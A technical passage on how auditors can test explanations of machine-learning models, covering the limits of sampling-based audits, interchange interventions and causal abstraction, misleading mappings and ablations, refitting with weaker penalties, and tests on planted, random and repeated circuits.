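These tests assume the auditor can collect enough cases where the explanation might fail. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves that this can be practically impossible for an auditor who sees only random cases, the model's decisions and the explanations. Rejected job applicants are in this position when they pool their letters to find out whether the company made up its explanations.

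They treat a local explanation as a simple rule together with the region in which the rule should hold. An explanation fails if its rule disagrees with the model on more than a chosen share γ of the cases in its region, and the auditor wants to estimate how many explanations fail. The difficulty depends mainly on λ, the share of all cases that fall in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, for any auditing method, there are models and explanations for which the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. They also give a method that always succeeds with about

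1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

cases, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here ε₁ is the relative error that the auditor will accept in the threshold γ, and ε₂ is the error that the auditor will accept in the final estimate.

One decision can't show whether a rule holds across a region, so the auditor needs other cases from the same region. If only one case in a million falls there, the auditor has to collect about a million cases to expect even one. Combining weak evidence from many regions doesn't help in the worst case, because the proof uses models for which a few cases per region reveal nothing.

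In the running example, the regions are large enough that an auditor could test a rule by sampling, though it would be tedious. Suppose the developer explains decisions in the rare group with the rule "the answer is the opposite of x". If the rule were right for only 95% of the group, a random sample of 59 members would include at least one error 95% of the time. The group makes up a twentieth of all cases, so the auditor would need about 1,180 random cases to get 59 members.

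With more features, regions can become extremely small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. An explanation that uses a straight boundary near a point on the outer sphere either disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. That is about one case in 20,000 with 10 features, and less than one in a billion with 20. They expect explanations of images to have similarly tiny regions, because an explanation of which pixels mattered in one photograph gives little information about any other natural photograph.

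A developer can exploit this by choosing a region that contains only the case being explained. The explanation can then never be wrong, but it tells people nothing beyond the decision itself. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore consider passing their audit necessary but not sufficient for trust, since an explanation could match the model throughout its region and still mislead in some other way.

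The result is less discouraging for an auditor who can submit invented cases. If the explanation states its region, the auditor can create cases inside it instead of waiting for them to turn up. But the cases have to be realistic, since a rule may fail on combinations of values that never occur, and the auditor may not know which ones do occur. The result also doesn't apply directly to SHAP, whose scores don't come with a region or a rule.

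Auditing may also be easier in typical cases than in the worst ones. *XAudit* (2022) studied how explanations can help an auditor test the model itself. Its worst-case results were pessimistic too, but in its experiments explanations significantly reduced the average number of queries. It leaves approximate or incorrect explanations to future work, so it offers little help to an auditor who doubts the explanations.

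### What to ask the developer for

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an auditor needs more access to the model than decisions and explanations provide. Some of the most useful information doesn't require the developer to reveal the model's weights. An auditor should ask for:

- the question that the explanation should answer, and the people it is for;
- the region in which each explanation should hold, stated so that the auditor can tell whether a new case falls inside it;
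- fidelity for each relevant group, with the number of cases and the way the developer counted errors;
- the data used to fit the explanation, and the results of every test on other data, including the failures;
- the settings that control how simple the explanation is, such as the maximum number of features, with results for less restrictive settings;
- the random seeds, and explanations produced with other seeds, because, as Biderman and colleagues point out, sparse autoencoders trained from different starting points can learn different features;
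- permission to submit invented cases to the same version of the model and the same explanation system that customers use;
- the results of tests in which readers could answer "cannot tell".

Each of these gives the auditor a specific claim to check, and checking it takes far fewer cases than searching for unknown failures. Suppose the developer states that an explanation has 95% fidelity for one group, and the auditor submits 59 cases from that group. If the claim is true, the auditor should find about three disagreements, and would find ten or more only about once in a thousand such checks. An auditor who finds that many has good reason to reject the claim, even without seeing inside the model.

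## What can an auditor learn with access to the model's internals?

An auditor who has a model's weights can read its activations, overwrite them and see how the answer changes. With the training data and enough computing power, the auditor can also retrain the model under different settings. Both help the auditor test how the model reaches its answers. In the running example, the three-split tree matches the network's answer on every case, so testing outputs can't show whether the network follows the tree's steps.

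### Swapping matching parts

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple account accurately describes the workings of a complicated system. The account is accurate if changing a part of it and changing the matching part of the system lead to the same result. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a general condition, which in simplified form is

τ(network after change i) = account after change ω(i)

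Here τ translates the network's state into the account's terms, and ω finds the change to the account that matches i.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, use a practical version of this condition, in which every change is a swap called an interchange intervention. The auditor picks a variable V in the account and the neurons N that are supposed to carry it, then takes three steps:

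1. Run the account and the network on a source input, s, and record the values of V and N.
2. Run both on a base input, b, but set V and N to the recorded values.
3. Check whether the two answers agree.

The account passes if, for every pair of inputs,

A(b, V ← V(s)) = M(b, N ← N(s))

where A is the account's answer and M is the network's. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the two sides are equal. If b and s are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so those pairs only measure fidelity.

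To apply this to the running example, suppose the network has two hidden units:

- h₁ = ReLU(x − g)
- h₂ = ReLU(g − x)

Here x and g (group membership) are 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The network answers "yes" if either unit, h₁ or h₂, is above zero. h₁ is above zero only for people who are outside the group and have x = 1, and h₂ only for people who are in the group and have x = 0.

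This network might check separately for each of these two kinds of people and answer "yes" if it detects either. It might instead store group membership and then use it to decide whether to reverse x, as the three-split tree does. Both explanations correctly predict the network's answer on all four possible inputs.

An auditor can distinguish the two accounts with a swap. Take two people outside the group, with x "no" for the base and "yes" for the source. If h₁ stored group membership, copying it from the source to the base would leave the answer at "no", because neither person is in the group. Instead, h₁ goes from 0 to 1 and the network answers "yes". Over all 16 pairs of inputs, the group-first account correctly predicts the results of only 9 swaps of h₁, 9 swaps of h₂, and 8 swaps of both units together, which is about as good as guessing. The account with two separate checks correctly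 predicts the result of every swap of either unit.

The tree is still harmless for predicting this network's decisions. But it would mislead an engineer who wanted to edit the unit that stores group membership to stop the network from reversing answers for the group, because the network has no such unit.

An account can also pass some tests and fail others. Geiger and Wu's team describe a network that works out whether two inputs, p and q, are both true. Its hidden units are h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q and h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q, and it answers "true" if they add up to more than 1. It is right on all four combinations of p and q. The natural account is that h₁ carries p and h₂ carries q. If only q is true in the base and only p in the source, copying h₁ from the source into the base should therefore produce "true". But the total is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network answers "false". The account fails 6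 of 32 such swaps, for an accuracy of 81.25%, because each unit also carries a little of the other input, and the total exceeds 1 only with those small contributions.

No ordinary input gives h₁ and h₂ those two values at once. The failure therefore does not matter to someone who only wants to predict the network's answers, but it does matter to someone who plans to edit the network.

### When the mapping does the work

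In a large network, one concept often involves many neurons that also help represent other concepts, so copying whole neurons would alter those concepts too. Researchers instead map the activations to new coordinates, make the swap there and map the result back. They usually train the mapping to make the swaps succeed, which makes the account more likely to pass whether it is right or wrong.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that almost any account can pass if there are no limits on the mapping. The theorem covers any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task whose steps can fit the order of the network's layers. Its main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every possible answer can be produced by some activation in each layer. The activations then identify the input, so a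 flexible enough mapping can work like a lookup table, sending every swapped state to an activation that gives the answer the account requires.

The experiments went further than the theorem because they included networks that could not do the task. They used sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The account being tested was that the model first works out the order in which the names appear and then uses it to choose a name. With a neural network as the mapping, this account reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights.

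The theorem shows that a suitable mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new cases. When Sutter and Minder's team tested the mapping on names absent from its training data, accuracy was low. Linear mappings, which can only rotate the coordinates, were much less able to compute the answer themselves. Their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability during training, although it sometimes exceeded that ability. An auditor should therefore prefer a simple mapping, test it on cases unlike those used to fit it, and repeat the procedure on a random network.

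Philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked what makes a physical system, such as a brain, count as carrying out a computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) recounts that early answers required only some mapping from physical states to computational ones, and that "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers to require more. Geiger, Harding and Icard think the question of which mappings to allow is best studied together with generalization and prediction. The result with new names fits this view.

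Even linear mappings can mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with an added neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female but doesn't connect to anything later in the model. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose the gender neuron's value, u, is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and the value along the verb direction, v, is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. A linear mapping can use u + v and u − v as its coordinates.

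The base sentence is "The man next to the counter", with u = −2 and v = −1. The source sentence has "woman" instead of "man", with u = 2 and v = −1. Copying u + v from the source changes it from −3 to 1, while u − v stays at −1. Converting back gives u = 0 and v = 1, so the model continues with "are". The swap makes it look as if the subject's gender controls the verb's number, even though the model never uses the gender neuron.

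In this example, ablating the gender neuron would expose the mistake because no output would change, but directions in real models are rarely completely disconnected from the output. The same paper reports finding such false features with linear mappings in two real tasks, subject–verb agreement and two-digit addition. It concludes that matching an account under swaps is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

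Ablation can also mislead an auditor about what neurons represent. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave a small language model questions about capital cities with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with values from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because their activations were nearly the same on every question. The model relied on these neurons, but Yavuz found no sign that they carried information about any particular city. An auditor who only set them to zero might have concluded that they store facts about capitals.

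### Putting back what the penalty removed

A swap tests an explanation that someone has already simplified. To find out whether a legibility penalty removed something important, an auditor can refit the model or explanation with a weaker penalty and see whether the conclusion changes.

The crosscoder, which compares a chat model with the original model it came from, gives a simple example. In the earlier calculation, a concept had a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the original. The penalty takes λ/2 off each length, down to a minimum of zero, so refitting gives:

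| Penalty λ | Length in chat model | Length in original | Apparent effect of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0 | Created the concept |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.05 | Strengthened the concept |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | Strengthened the concept |

Physicists check the ideal gas law in much the same way, by putting back terms of the virial expansion and seeing how much the predicted pressure changes. They can do this without every term, and the auditor can likewise stop before reaching λ = 0.

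The penalties must be weak enough to reveal the exception. In the running example, it returns to the tree only when λ falls below 0.025. An auditor who tried 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 would get the one-split tree each time and might wrongly call the result stable. The threshold is half the group's share of the cases, so finding a similar exception in a group with 1% of cases would require a λ below 0.005.

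Some distortions remain no matter how far an auditor reduces λ, the weight on the sparsity penalty. In absorption, for example, a latent for "starts with S" doesn't activate on "short". This lowers the penalty at every λ above zero, so absorption can appear in every refit.

Physicists also have an advantage that auditors lack, because the terms of the virial expansion come in a fixed order and theory gives the size of each one. Refitting a neural network or a sparse autoencoder with a different penalty can change many parts at once, and some of them would have changed with a new random seed alone. The auditor therefore needs several refits at each penalty setting, to compare the changes between settings with the variation within one.

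Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested how much their results depended on such a setting. They looked for circuits that copy a word from earlier in a text, using a search that deletes a connection if removing it changes the output by less than a threshold. Like a higher λ, a higher threshold gives smaller circuits. Moving to the next threshold up or down changed circuit size by a factor of about two to three, but it changed their main result, how much connections found with one kind of word also help with others, by at most 5.5 percentage points. An auditor could therefore rely on that result but not on the number of connections.

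Such checks take a lot of computing. The full search took about 736 GPU-hours for models with at most 1.4 billion parameters, and Makou and colleagues say this limited how many settings and repeats they could try.

### Networks with a known answer

When a tool finds a circuit in a real model, an auditor has no known mechanism to check it against. The auditor can first test the tool on a network whose mechanism is known. Lange and colleagues did this with a small network they built by hand, and found that cross-layer transcoders replaced two steps with a lookup table.

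Designers can also train a known mechanism into a network. During training, the method from Geiger and Wu's team swaps activations between two inputs, calculates the answer the chosen account requires, and adjusts the weights towards that answer. If the training error reaches zero, the account is guaranteed to be a causal abstraction of the network. In the example with p and q, a single adjustment raised the swap accuracy from 81.25% to 100%, and the network still answered every ordinary input correctly.

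A negative result is more convincing when the same tools can detect a mechanism that researchers have planted. Makou and colleagues found no good evidence that language models use different mechanisms to copy rare and common words, but their tools might have missed a difference. To test the tools, they trained small transformers on a task in which one cue meant "copy from the text" and another meant "answer from memory". Ablation confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the circuit search detected the difference in those six. The search can therefore find mechanisms that are this distinct, but it might still miss a subtler difference. A planted mechanism may also be tidier than one that a large model learns on its own.

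Random networks test for the opposite error, in which a tool finds something impressive that training did not put there. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted sparse autoencoders to trained language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and to copies with random weights. A separate language model described each latent from the text that activated it, then used that description to judge whether highlighted tokens in new examples activated the latent.

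In many settings, descriptions of latents from random models scored about as well as those from trained ones. The gap was clearer in the smallest models and narrowed in larger ones. The test could still produce a bad score. Scores fell to near chance when Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, so that a word no longer had a consistent representation.

A latent from a random model can have a correct and readable label, because even a random network gives each word its own pattern of activations, and a latent can detect one word's pattern. The label is true of the network but describes something that was already in the input. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model learned the concept or uses it to produce its answers.

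The study also doesn't rule out that autoencoders find something real in trained models. Latents in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while latents in the random models responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. The range of tokens is only a rough measure of abstraction, but it distinguished the trained models from the random ones when the standard scores did not. The similarity in standard scores may also be specific to language, since other researchers found that autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. An auditor who receives a high readability score should ask for the score of a random copy of the model, and for at least one measure on which the two differ.

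### Different circuits that pass the same tests

Repeating an analysis with other random seeds, examples or tools can show which parts of the result depend on the method. If a circuit changes completely between runs, its individual connections deserve little weight. A circuit that stays the same is more credible, though tools with the same penalty can produce the same error every time.

Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models, using words from four frequency ranges and a mixture of all four. Two circuits extracted with different examples from the same range shared 79.5% of their combined connections in the smallest model, but only 38.5% in the largest. Circuits from different ranges shared slightly less, 76.3% and 36.6%. Someone who compared one circuit for rare words with one for common words could easily mistake variation caused by the choice of examples for a difference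 in how the model treats them.

But the circuits had similar functions. Connections that appeared in only one range's circuit improved performance on the other ranges 81–97% as much as on their own range. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most ranges were enough to reach at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. Makou and colleagues therefore suggest repeating a circuit search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

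Disagreement between tools is also hard to interpret, because one tool may be worse. Circuits found by a faster method overlapped 28–60% with those found by the main search. But in models above 160 million parameters, the faster method's circuits recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while circuits of the same size from the main search recovered 79–99%.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, show that many explanations of a network can pass even exhaustive testing. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and tested every possible circuit in it. They found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer, each with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates. When they started instead from two candidate algorithms, they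 found 159 ways to map one or the other onto the network with perfect swap accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

The median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training one network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. The networks were tiny and the tasks simple, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models needs to show why.

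Two studies of language models suggest that it doesn't. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that complete sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty on reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet each chose the right name every time. Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task coexist in normal operation.

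The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the two perfect scores suggest. A search over connections can assemble a circuit that the full model does not use, as happened with the nonsense task in the pruning experiments. When Chen and colleagues removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, even though about 93% of the second circuit's connections remained. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

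Yavuz tested smaller groups of neurons by changing their activations in the full model. A Goodfire essay had reported that removing 18 neurons from a language model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz produced the same change in smaller models by copying in the activations of 12 neurons from a question whose answer was "Simba", then tested all 4,096 subsets of those neurons. In one model, four neurons were enough to change the answer. Across three models and a range of two-step questions, copying 12 neurons' activations changed the answer in 28 cases. In 17 of those, either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough. A group of neurons can therefore be enough to change an answer even when the model also represents that answer elsewhere.

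Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can be useful for prediction or control without being the only valid one. If several circuits predict the same result for every change the auditor cares about, the auditor can use any of them. But an auditor who wants to know whether removing a circuit will stop a harmful behaviour has to check whether another route produces it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that agreement under interventions does not show where the network represents each variable, so claims about location need more evidence than swap accuracy.

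When two accounts conflict, the most useful next step is to look for a change for which they predict different results, such as the swap of h₁ in the running example. An auditor who can't make any such change should report only what the accounts have in common.

### Choosing a test

The table includes the main tests that need only inputs and outputs, since an auditor with the weights should run those too.

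| Test | Access needed | Distortion it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity for each group | Inputs and outputs | An exception hidden by an average |
| New kinds of case | Inputs and outputs | Failure outside the familiar range |
| Questions with a "cannot tell" option | The explanation and its readers | Readers who don't know its limits |
| Swapping matching parts | Activations | Right answers explained by the wrong steps |
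| Refitting with weaker penalties | Data and computing for new fits | Difference-makers that the penalty removed |
| Network with a planted mechanism | The explanation tool | Mechanisms that the tool misses or rewrites |
| Network with random weights | The tool and the model's design | Readable results that don't depend on training |
| Other seeds, examples and tools | Weights and computing for repeats | Details that depend on the search |
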